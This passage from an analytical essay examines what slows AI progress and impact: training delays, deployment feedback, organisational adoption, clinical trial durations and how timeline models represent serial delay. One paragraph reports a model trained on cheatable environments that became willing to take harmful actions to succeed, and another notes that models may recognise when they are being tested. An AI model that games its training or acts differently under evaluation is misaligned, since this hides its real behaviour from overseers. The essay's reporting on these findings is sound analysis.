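Anthropic later postponed the start of pretraining from November to January and planned to use the time to strengthen security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the postponement did not follow a specific incident. Smaller-scale research continues but will make up only part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei may extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

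In principle, Anthropic could later make up the six weeks by using more compute. A 90-day run would have to finish in 48 days, which would take almost twice as many chips even if the chips stayed as efficient. But a company with that many spare chips would probably have planned a larger or shorter run.

Outsiders cannot verify most of these dates. The techtrenches.dev commentary points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. But the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, so the postponement was probably real. Its exact length is harder to confirm.

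Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait would add about 16% to a three-month generation but would triple the length of a one-week generation. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier company. If companies had to wait that long before using each new model to build its successor, they could produce only about four to six generations a year, even if research and training took no time. Such a rule would set a minimum for the generation time in Ord's analysis, although a government or company could change the rule at any time.

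### Whether capabilities need feedback from users

Some people expect AI progress to depend on deployment, because developers learn from real use what their models cannot do. OpenAI, for example, used feedback from ChatGPT users to improve GPT-4. If every generation needed such lessons from the one before, the time it takes to release a model, for people to adopt it and for developers to observe its use would add directly to AI timelines.

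Wide use reveals rare failures that tests miss. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. A failure that happens once in a million tasks had only about a 5% chance of appearing in 54,000. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would appear about once a day. OpenAI also notes that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits how much a simulation can reveal about their behaviour outside tests.

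The usual reply is that simulated environments and internal use provide feedback sooner. Before release, a developer can run thousands of simulated tasks in parallel and grade them automatically. The Codex simulation shows how internal use can supply realistic tasks. Before its public release, OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra reached that score without feedback from its own customers, although customers' use of earlier models may have helped.

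This reply seems strong for programming and cybersecurity, where a computer can often check the result. Earlier models also remain in use while the next one trains, so developers keep getting feedback and seldom have to stop and wait for it. However, that feedback may be out of date if the new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

Training in simulated environments can also teach models unwanted behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had learned to cheat or that reviewers had found vulnerable to cheating. The model was willing to take potentially harmful actions to succeed at its tasks. Ordinary tests before release don't always catch such problems. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models later showed in outside cybersecurity tests, and it has since added tests for that behaviour. In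 this case, further evaluation revealed the problem without the need for wide public use.

Real use is harder to replace when the result takes a long time to appear or depends on other people. A company that asks a model for a marketing plan may not know for months whether the plan worked. A simulation could give an answer in minutes, but only by assuming how customers would react, which is what the company needs to find out.

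## Adoption by organisations and experiments in the physical world

A released model changes the economy only when businesses, hospitals and governments use it. Forecasts of transformative AI are about its effects, so a forecaster has to estimate both when AI systems will be capable of those effects and when they will occur. If capable systems exist in 2032 and organisations need ten years to reorganise around them, a forecast based on compute totals could date the systems correctly and still predict their economic effects ten years too early.

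Slow adoption delays the systems themselves much less, since AI companies can use new models in their own research without waiting for customers. Weak sales would still cause some delay, because they leave less money for chips.

### What organisations have to learn

Suppose an insurance company buys an AI system that can process claims. Connecting it to the company's records might take a few weeks. Managers then have to decide which claims the system may settle alone and who checks the others. Employees who used to process claims need training to supervise the system or to do something else. Most managers will want to see the system handle a few hundred claims before they trust it with all of them, and the company will discover some mistakes only when a customer appeals or an auditor examines the year's accounts. The company may then divide the work differently and start another trial.

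With enough chips, an insurer's AI system could process a year's claims in an afternoon, but appeals would still take months to come in. The insurer can save time by testing the system on old claims whose outcomes it already knows. However, those claims can't show how customers and fraudsters will behave once they learn that software makes the decisions.

### How factories adopted electric motors

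Economists often compare AI with electricity, which took about forty years to transform American factories. Manufacturers first used electric motors in the early 1880s, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Electric motors still supplied under 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

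In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first used electric motors to turn shorter shafts, each driving a group of machines. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through the factory faster. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories and shut down one department without stopping the rest.

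Most owners didn't rebuild before the 1920s because their old factories still worked and replacing them would have lost money. When they did rebuild, productivity rose quickly. US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

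Organisational learning accounts for only part of the forty years. Electricity became much cheaper for factories after about 1914, as large regional power companies replaced factories' own generators, so many owners had good reason to wait until then. David and Wright also attribute part of the surge to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which encouraged employers to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer.

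The electrical case is therefore a poor basis for predicting a forty-year delay for AI, because most companies can use AI through computers they already own. It is better evidence that a company with a working system may rationally put off replacing it with a better one.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) attribute this partly to how output is measured. A company that adopts a major new technology also has to redesign its processes and train its staff. The results of this work are valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count them as output.

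For example, suppose a company with 100 employees assigns ten of them to redesign its work for a year. If everyone else produces as much as before, the company's measured output per employee falls by about 10%. After the redesign, output rises by more than the measured inputs can explain. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, so a plot of the error over time dips and then rises, like a J.

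Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the uncounted investment from stock-market values. If a company buys a million dollars' worth of computers and its market value rises by several million, they treat the difference as the value of the training and redesign that went with the computers. With this adjustment, the level of US productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

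That gap was still widening thirty years after Solow's remark, so weak productivity statistics are poor evidence that a technology is useless, and equally poor evidence that it will pay off later, since a technology that never becomes useful would also produce them. The estimates depend on investors valuing companies correctly, and they would overstate the hidden investment if a company's share price rose because it faced little competition. For AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found effects that were "small but growing", but that was before companies had language models to adopt.

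### A company that tried to double its output

Software companies should be among the fastest to adopt AI, since their work is already digital. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before merging. The company put no limit on engineers' spending on AI tools.

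He and colleagues examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company therefore reached its target, but only in the tenth month.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, which removes changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain came with further use. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

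The gradual rise looks like learning, but better models could also explain it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during the study, while developers were using AI more, and the data can't separate the two causes. Productive developers also accumulate more AI use because they write more code. If better models caused most of the rise, a company that started later with those models could get the same gain without waiting nine months.

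Code review had trouble keeping up. Pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied more on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
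| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This delay is institutional, and the company shortened it for many pull requests by letting software approve them. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that figure excludes faults that take longer to appear. A company that reviews less code before release may have to find more of these faults afterwards.

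More AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean a longer wait for maintainers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it covered, maintainers closed pull requests (proposed code changes) faster on average when a person had written them with AI help than when a person or an AI had written them alone. They closed most of the AI-assisted ones without any explicit review.

Writing more code also doesn't produce proportionally more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Amdahl's formula would give this result if coding had taken a little over a third of the time needed for a release and had become 2.8 times as fast. Another possible explanation is that some of the extra activity produced code nobody needed.

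### How far adoption has spread

Estimates of how many companies use AI depend heavily on the question. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the employment-weighted share at 11% in late 2025, slightly lower than before. Some managers may have answered no because their staff used AI only for tasks like writing emails. More recent Census figures show the share of US firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% over eight months in which the question stayed the same.

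A survey of executives at about 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found much wider use. The share of companies using some kind of AI was 69%, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese technology press report on the survey. In Britain, the share rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% by January 2026, according to *High hopes* (2026).

About 89% of executives at these companies reported that AI had not affected productivity over the previous three years, and the average effect was a 0.29% gain in sales per employee. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the following three years, although 60% expected no effect. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, so they may not have noticed gains among more junior staff. The survey also ended in January 2026, too early to capture much of the effect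 of that year's models.

Even businesses that adopt AI readily often don't fully integrate it into their main operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had completed the bank's US training programme for small businesses. The share using AI had risen from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. About 77% wanted more training and resources. These owners had chosen to take a business course, so they probably adopt new tools more readily than most.

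The surveys fit the early stage of a J-curve, in which companies spend time on a technology before it pays off. They also fit a simpler account in which most companies use AI for minor tasks and have invested little in anything that could pay off later.

### "AI as normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, are the best-known defenders of the view that adoption will be slow. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's transformative effects will take decades, according to the commentary *Lab vs. Life*. They still expect AI to be important, and compare it with electricity.

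They divide the path from research to social change into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Narayanan has illustrated them with AI for programming:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each person |

People learn new tools slowly, but the last stage can be slower still because organisations, laws and industries may have to change together. Air traffic control, which no single airline or airport can modernise alone, is an example Narayanan and Kapoor give in a later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. It still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the disadvantages of keeping it have become obvious.

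They expect gradual effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They doubt that an AI able to improve itself would make much difference, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI, such as the need to pass laws or get a hospital's departments to agree on a new procedure.

Narayanan cites ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as evidence that people adopt even free improvements slowly. Nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users used them on a given day, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive cited by the technology publisher O'Reilly. Use of reasoning rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chooses when to reason, so the developer removed much of the delay with one change to the product. Developers can also send staff to help customers adopt AI, as OpenAI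 has done with the tractor maker John Deere.

The four stages are hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. Their estimate that the process will take decades is more contentious. Someone could accept that AI must pass through all four stages and still expect this to take five years, because the software arrives over the internet and can help install itself, train users and provide support. Factory electrification shows only that adaptation can take decades.

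### Experiments that take a fixed time

Some of the effects people hope for from AI, such as cures for diseases, depend on discoveries about the physical world. In 2008 the writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can make such discoveries. His essay *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, criticises a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some by courier and has a working nanomachine within days. Kelly accepts that such an AI might exist by 2045, but he objects that existing papers don't contain enough data for anyone to learn from them how cells age, and that experiments on living things take days, months or years.

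Clinical trials are a clear example. To learn whether a drug improves survival after five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years, however many they recruit. Drug trials also usually run in sequence, from a small one that checks safety to a large one that measures the benefit. Suppose a company takes four years to find a promising drug and then six years to complete three trials. If AI finds the drug in a month, the whole process still takes just over six years, which is only about 1.6 times as fast.

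Larger trials can sometimes finish sooner. If a trial has to continue until 300 patients have died, and 10% of patients die each year, it takes about a year with 3,000 patients and about five weeks with 30,000, not counting the time to recruit them. But a five-week trial can only show whether the drug prevents deaths in the first five weeks, so it would miss the benefit of a drug that slows a disease over several years, and any harm that takes years to appear.

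Simulations could replace some experiments. Kelly replies that researchers must still check a simulation against the real process, and that this check can go no faster than the process itself. Protein folding partly supports both sides. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes, which saves a great deal of laboratory work. But it was trained on structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over about fifty years. In fields without such data, researchers have to collect it first.

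In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei lists five things that could hold back a highly intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics. He still predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. Kelly and Amodei agree that experiments take time but differ over how many must happen in sequence.

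### Ways around the delays

AI companies can adopt their own systems first, and Anthropic's figures on its own coding and research are good evidence that they do. This early use can make capable systems arrive sooner, but it does little to reorganise hospitals or shorten clinical trials. It therefore answers the objection that adoption is slow much better for forecasts of capabilities than for forecasts of economic change.

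New companies might overtake old ones that are slow to adapt. The history of electrification offers some evidence for this, since the gains came largely from new factories built around individual motors. He et al. found a similar pattern within their software company. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the same company owned them all, so the comparison doesn't show that new companies beat old ones. A new company also needs customers, money and sometimes a licence. It might replace an accounting firm within a few years, but it can't simply bypass a national air traffic control system.

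AI workers could also share what they learn. A company that hires a thousand people has to train each of them, but if one AI system learns a job, the company can copy it a thousand times. Copying software is easy, so this seems likely to remove much of the time spent on training. There is much less evidence that AI systems can learn a job by doing it and pass on the result reliably. Much of what an organisation learns also concerns its own customers and procedures, so it may be of little use to other organisations or too valuable to share with them.

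Better design could reduce the number of experiments. Amodei argues that many clinical trials are long and expensive because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of data to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many. AlphaFold is evidence that good predictions can replace some laboratory work, but there is little evidence yet that AI can design drugs with much larger benefits.

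Running fewer experiments would save a lot of time where each one depends on the last. If a cure takes five successive two-year experiments, researchers need ten years. If better predictions let them skip three, they need four years. Even if the AI's first design were correct, they would still need one two-year experiment to confirm it.

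## How timeline models represent delay

Forecasters rarely include a rule in their models that makes one step wait for another. They usually represent delay indirectly, by assuming slower growth in compute, applying a penalty to large research teams, or correcting the final result by hand. These methods can produce similar forecasts when progress is slow but very different ones when AI speeds it up.

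### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 draft report, often called "biological anchors" after its comparisons with biology, dates transformative AI to when a developer can afford a large enough training run. Its median is about 2050. The report accounts for calendar time mainly through growth rates. According to Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, it assumes that FLOP per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms each double about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest run grows by only 3% a year after reaching around $200 billion.

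Some skills may be slow to learn because a model has to think or act for weeks before it finds out how well it did. Cotra accounts for this by converting the time into compute. A model that needs a month for each piece of training data, instead of ten seconds, needs about five orders of magnitude more FLOP. At half an order of magnitude a year, that much compute takes ten years to accumulate, so the predicted date moves later. But Cotra assumes the run is possible as soon as the compute is available. If each of 1,000 successive updates had to wait for a month's work, training would take 83 years on any number of chips.

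The compute requirement also hides some research time. Davidson, who starts from Cotra's distribution, defines the requirement as the amount of compute experts in 2020 would have needed to train the AI, given two to five years to experiment with that much compute and design the training run. When compute grows gradually, researchers can do much of this experimenting along the way. If it grew a hundredfold in a year, they might still have most of the experimenting left to do when the chips arrived.

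### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson added a simulation in which AI speeds up research and the economy before it can do everything. His median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks is 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors with the same compute requirements. (Full automation is a more demanding milestone than Cotra's, hence 2053 and not 2050.)

The simulation includes an explicit lag between hardware research and the resulting chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build factories first. Hardware progress also responds slowly to changes in spending, because it depends on all the research spending so far. If growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%.

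Davidson's model penalizes parallel research, so ten researchers make more progress in ten years than a hundred make in one. This penalty is the third most important parameter for his results, after the compute requirement and the gap between partial and full automation. The model represents experiments as a limited supply of compute, so a shortage can slow research, but an experiment has no duration of its own.

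The definition of "readily" allows for another delay. AI can readily do a task if organisations that prioritised the necessary changes could make them within a year. The simulation counts the task as soon as AI meets that standard, so up to a year of reorganisation may still remain.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes growth in AI's capabilities from growth in its impact. He considers impact more important but harder to forecast, and acknowledges that his impact measures "don't account for various possible delays". In the median simulation, world output doubles every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model has no deployment lags. But lags could also make the eventual change more sudden. If organisations take ten years to adopt weak AI and one year to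 adopt strong AI, much of the impact of both could arrive together.

His correction for lags and unmodelled work lengthens the transition by roughly 30%, so it is least adequate for short transitions, where delays matter most. It adds three years to a ten-year transition but only about three months to one of 0.8 years, which is enough time for a single large training run but not for testing or deployment as well. His central estimate stays at about three years because he also gives more weight to sudden jumps in AI progress, which largely offsets the correction. His 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20.

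Assumptions about compute move the dates much further. Lowering the median requirement from about 1e36 to 1e31 FLOP brings full automation forward from 2043 to 2033. A later update raised the assumed growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year and made one other major change. The two changes together moved the mean date for full automation to 2030 and the central scenario to 2027 or 2028.

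### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects a similar account of automation to a model of the whole economy, in which a single planner decides how much to invest. With its median parameters, AI becomes able to do all economic tasks in about 2034. Epoch AI cautions that such results are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions.

*GATE* turns the lead time for new compute into a higher price. If the planner expands the stock of compute quickly, each chip costs more:

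cost relative to the normal price = ((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χx)

Here x measures how fast the stock expands, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2. Suppose that χ is 3, and that x is 1 when the planner adds as much compute in a year as already exists. Doubling the stock in a year then costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding ten times the existing stock costs 44 times the normal price. A planner who will pay that much gets the chips immediately. A real buyer would still have to wait for the factory, which, according to an estimate that *GATE* cites, takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production.

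The model also assumes continuous training, in which each day's compute adds to the largest training run and the AI can use the gain at once. Epoch AI argues that this is reasonable because developers train in many overlapping stages and because the latest compute dominates the total when budgets grow exponentially. The simplification matters little when compute grows at a moderate pace. A developer whose newest model is six months old is behind by a factor of two if training compute grows fourfold a year, but by a factor of ten if effective compute grows a hundredfold a year.

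Workers in *GATE* adjust equally abruptly. After AI automates their tasks, they either move to other tasks without retraining or leave the labour force for good. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go, which can delay investment, but this uncertainty ends as soon as training reaches the relevant amount of compute.

The paper acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute cannot represent steps that no amount of parallel hardware will speed up, and that AI could therefore reach important levels of automation earlier or later than the model predicts. Epoch AI's later article on lead times adds that models like GATE "do not very explicitly model serial time bottlenecks", and that slower growth in compute should moderate the economic effects these models predict.

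### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The modellers estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires by extrapolating METR's time horizons. That trend already reflects past training runs, tests and other delays, so the forecast accounts for such delays as long as they take up the same share of the work as before.

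The model then works out how much faster AI makes software research. All inputs are relative to a starting level of 1:

1. serial coding labour = (coding labour)^λ, with λ about 0.5
2. useful experiment compute = (experiment compute)^ζ, with ζ about 0.65
3. experiment throughput = [α × (useful experiment compute)^ρ + (1 − α) × (serial coding labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ about −0.155
4. research effort = research taste × experiment throughput
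5. rate of change of software ∝ software^(1−β) × research effort

The first line is the parallel penalty, under which 100 times as much coding labour provides 100^0.5, or 10, times as much serial labour. The second line is a similar discount for compute, so 10 times as many chips for experiments count as 10^0.65, or about 4.5, times as many.

The third line combines labour and compute. Because ρ is negative, each becomes less useful when the other is scarce. The share α sets the weight of compute. Research taste, in the fourth line, is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7. The last line is the Jones equation from the discussion of research teams, in which β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

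Better software raises effective compute, which allows AI to automate more coding and gives it better research taste. As AI systems improve, they replace the researchers whose taste they surpass. More automated coding and better taste both speed up research, which improves software again. None of these equations contains a lag, so a new algorithm makes the AI researchers better at once, whereas in Davidson's retraining model they improve only after more training.

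Coding labour comes from many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. If AI provides unlimited labour on half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, but total coding labour rises only 2.8-fold. If AI does so on 90% of tasks, the total rises 32-fold, which the parallel penalty reduces to 5.6-fold. Partial automation therefore helps research much less than one might expect from the share of code that AI writes.

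### The ceiling at unlimited labour

If compute stays fixed, extra coders can speed up experiments only so far. As labour grows without limit, the labour term in the third equation falls to zero, because a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. That leaves

maximum throughput = α^(1/ρ)

when experiment compute is at its starting level of 1. The modellers are very unsure about this maximum. Their 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the starting pace. Reversing the formula gives α as the maximum raised to the power ρ. With ρ at −0.155, the interval corresponds to values of α from 0.90 down to 0.44.

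| Maximum speed-up | α | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Speed-up from a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 201 | 0.44 | 3.3 | 19 |

The middle row is the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale. At that value, ten times the experiment compute with no extra labour makes experiments 2.5 times as productive, a slightly larger gain than from a hundred times the labour with no extra compute. Both increases together make experiments about six times as productive.

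The pace of research approaches its ceiling very slowly as coding labour grows. In the middle row, even a million times as much coding labour gives less than a third of the maximum pace. Most of the slowdown comes from diminishing returns long before research gets near the ceiling of 20. Ten times the experiment compute raises that ceiling to about 89, and better taste multiplies the pace further.

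### A draft with a clock for each experiment

*Pseudocode for the model*, a set of unfinished notes for an earlier simulation by the same forecasters, gives calendar time a much more direct role. It describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has a separate time, in weeks, for design, software design, programming, running and analysis. AI speeds up every part except the run, which gets shorter only when researchers monitor it more efficiently.

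Suppose an experiment takes one week to design, three to prepare the software, four to run and one to analyze. If AI makes everything except the run a hundred times faster, the result arrives after just over four weeks instead of nine. The team can run up to three experiments at once. Without AI, each experiment takes five weeks of the team's time, so the team finishes one every five weeks. With AI, it finishes one every 1.35 weeks, or 3.7 times as many. Infinitely fast researchers would raise that only to 3.75 times, because each run would still occupy one of the three slots for four weeks.

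Better judgement helps in this simulation too. A team with a taste of 10 looks at ten random experiments and chooses the one with the largest expected gain per week of its own work. The notes describe this rule as flawed because it ignores how long the experiment runs, which a very fast thinker should care about most.

Each experiment in the simulation has a minimum duration, but the experiments don't depend on one another. A team picks from the same pool regardless of what it has learned, so the simulation leaves out cases where researchers need one result to design the next test. The limit of three experiments per team stays fixed, although the notes suggest that it should rise. The notes contain no forecast, so they don't show how much these delays would change a forecast date.

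### What an exponent leaves out

An exponent, λ, lowers the output from each extra unit of labour or compute, but it sets no minimum duration. With λ at 0.5, research that takes one team 100 weeks takes 10,000 similar teams one week and a million teams a tenth of a week. With enough labour, any piece of research in the model can be made as short as the modeller likes.

An exponent can still represent duplicated work, time spent on coordination and the tendency to try the best ideas first. If the modeller fits it to past data, it also reflects some of the time researchers spent waiting. But the fitted exponent becomes misleading when AI shortens every part of research except the waiting.

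The ten-month project from the discussion of Amdahl's law shows this. AI can speed up nine months of the project, and the other month is a fixed wait. At first, each 1% increase in the speed of the part AI can accelerate makes the whole project about 0.9% faster. A modeller who saw only that early stage would reasonably choose an exponent of 0.9.

| Speed of the work | Actual speed of the project | Prediction from an exponent of 0.9 |
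|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 7.9 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 63 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 501 times |

The two versions give almost the same result at twice the speed, which is roughly METR's 2026 estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. At a hundred times the speed, the version with the exponent overstates progress almost sevenfold. Lowering the exponent doesn't correct the error at every speed. An exponent of 0.5 gives a speed-up of 10 at a hundred times the speed, which is close to the correct figure, but it gives too low a speed-up at ten times the speed (3.2) and too high a speed-up at a thousand times (32).

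The third equation of the AI Futures Model improves on a simple exponent by capping the rate of progress for a given amount of compute and taste, but it doesn't set a minimum time before any result arrives. Under the model's rule for taste, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have a taste of around 50, unless it reached the model's limit on taste. With that taste, a hundred times the coding labour and α at 0.63, research would go about 107 times as fast as at the start. A year's progress would then take three and a half days, even if the experiments behind it took a week each.

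It may still be possible to make a year's progress in three and a half days, because a developer could run many week-long experiments in parallel and get results every day from those started a week earlier. The model's estimate would then be roughly right after the first week. It would be wrong if the progress required a series of experiments that each depended on the previous result, because AI researchers could then complete only one a week. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how long these series are, and none of these models has a parameter for that.

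Explicit delays also have a weakness, because modellers have to guess them. Someone who writes a three-month training run into a model of 2035 assumes that developers will not have found a way to shorten it. An exponent at least avoids false precision about which steps will remain slow. The choice between the two probably matters less than uncertainty about compute in forecasts where AI speeds up research two- or threefold, but it may determine the result in forecasts of a hundredfold speed-up.

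### What changed between forecasts

The effect of experiments on dates is easiest to see by comparing the AI Futures Model with the timelines model that Kokotajlo and Lifland published alongside AI 2027 in April 2025. With median parameters, the older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially. The new one, with Lifland's median parameters, predicts December 2031. The modellers trace the five-year difference to four changes:

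| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| The leading project's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Software progress needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mainly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |

The two years in the first row come partly from correcting the older model, which overstated how much early AI systems would help and did not properly account for improvements getting harder to find. So only about one year of the five reflects the need for experiments, and that year comes from the supply of compute for them, not from how long they take.

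Like Davidson, the modellers adjust their results by hand. Lifland's parameters give a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. He moves it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown errors in the model and shortages of data. Kokotajlo moves his own result from 2029 to 2030. After the automated coder, the median simulation with Lifland's parameters takes about five years to reach superintelligence. Lifland himself expects two years and Kokotajlo one and a half, in part because AI might also speed up chip design and production, which the model omits.

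In January 2026 the modellers corrected an error in their published comparison, which moved the new model's coder milestone slightly later and made the period after it slightly longer. Evidence from later in the year mostly supports earlier dates. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the automated coder arrives in 2034 if time horizons grow exponentially at their long-run rate, but in 2030 if they double every four months. Time horizons doubled about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which favours 2030, although METR's measurements become unreliable at around the time horizons that the next few doublings would reach.

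The 2026 data also provide a rough check on the ceiling. In surveys cited in the Q2.5 2026 timelines update, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding four times faster. If that amounts to having four times as much coding labour, the middle value of α implies that research goes 1.3 times as fast. If it amounts to each coder working four times faster, with no parallel penalty, research goes 1.6 times as fast. Both figures fall within METR's plausible range for Anthropic of 1.3 to 3 times, around an estimate of about twofold.

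The lowest ceiling fits METR's range less well. If unlimited coders could only double the pace of research, a fourfold gain in coding would raise that pace by at most 14%, which is below the range. The employees probably overestimated their gains, which widens the gap. However, AI may also have helped Anthropic's researchers choose better experiments, and the ceiling doesn't limit gains from that.

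### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A model can predict rapid progress without predicting that progress will keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index now makes AI research about 9% more productive, less than the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

On one reading of the threshold, each point makes the next one 15% harder to gain. AI makes up for 9%, so the developer has to increase its other inputs by about 5.5% per point (1.15 / 1.09) to cover the rest. Companies have been adding staff and chips much faster than many points a year would require, so progress can continue and even speed up while the feedback remains too weak to sustain itself. If growth in compute slowed, as Epoch AI's lead-time extrapolation predicts, the weakness of the feedback would become noticeable.

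The AI Futures Model gives a similar central answer using a different method. Its modellers ask whether progress would accelerate after full automation if only research taste improved, with no extra compute or coding. In the median case it would not, because each doubling of the speed of research would take about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings would get faster. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 13 years when each takes 20% longer than the last, but about 19 months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, which is roughly the pace in the AI 2027 model.

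Neither test depends on how long a training run or an experiment takes. A delay changes when the benefits of a better AI arrive, not how large they are, so on its own it doesn't turn strong feedback into weak feedback. It can still slow progress, and the effect grows as progress speeds up. Suppose the index rises 12 points a year and researchers start using each improved AI six months late. They are then always six points behind. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, their research is about 1.7 times less productive than it would be without the wait. That gap stays constant while the pace is steady. If the pace doubles, the same six months leave them 12 points behind, and their research is about 2.8 times less productive.

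Delays may also affect the 9% figure, which comes from speed-ups that engineers report. If coding gets faster but experiments do not, waiting takes up more of each research cycle, and the next point on the index should add less than the last. So far, the gain per point seems to be rising, which suggests that there is still enough work for better AI to speed up. The rise could also mean that engineers have become more enthusiastic about their tools.

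### The models compared

This table gives the delay each model contains beyond slower growth in compute, and how that delay changes the model's dates where anyone has worked it out. It also includes two models of a single delay from earlier sections.

| Model | Delay included | Method | Effect on dates |
|---|---|---|---|
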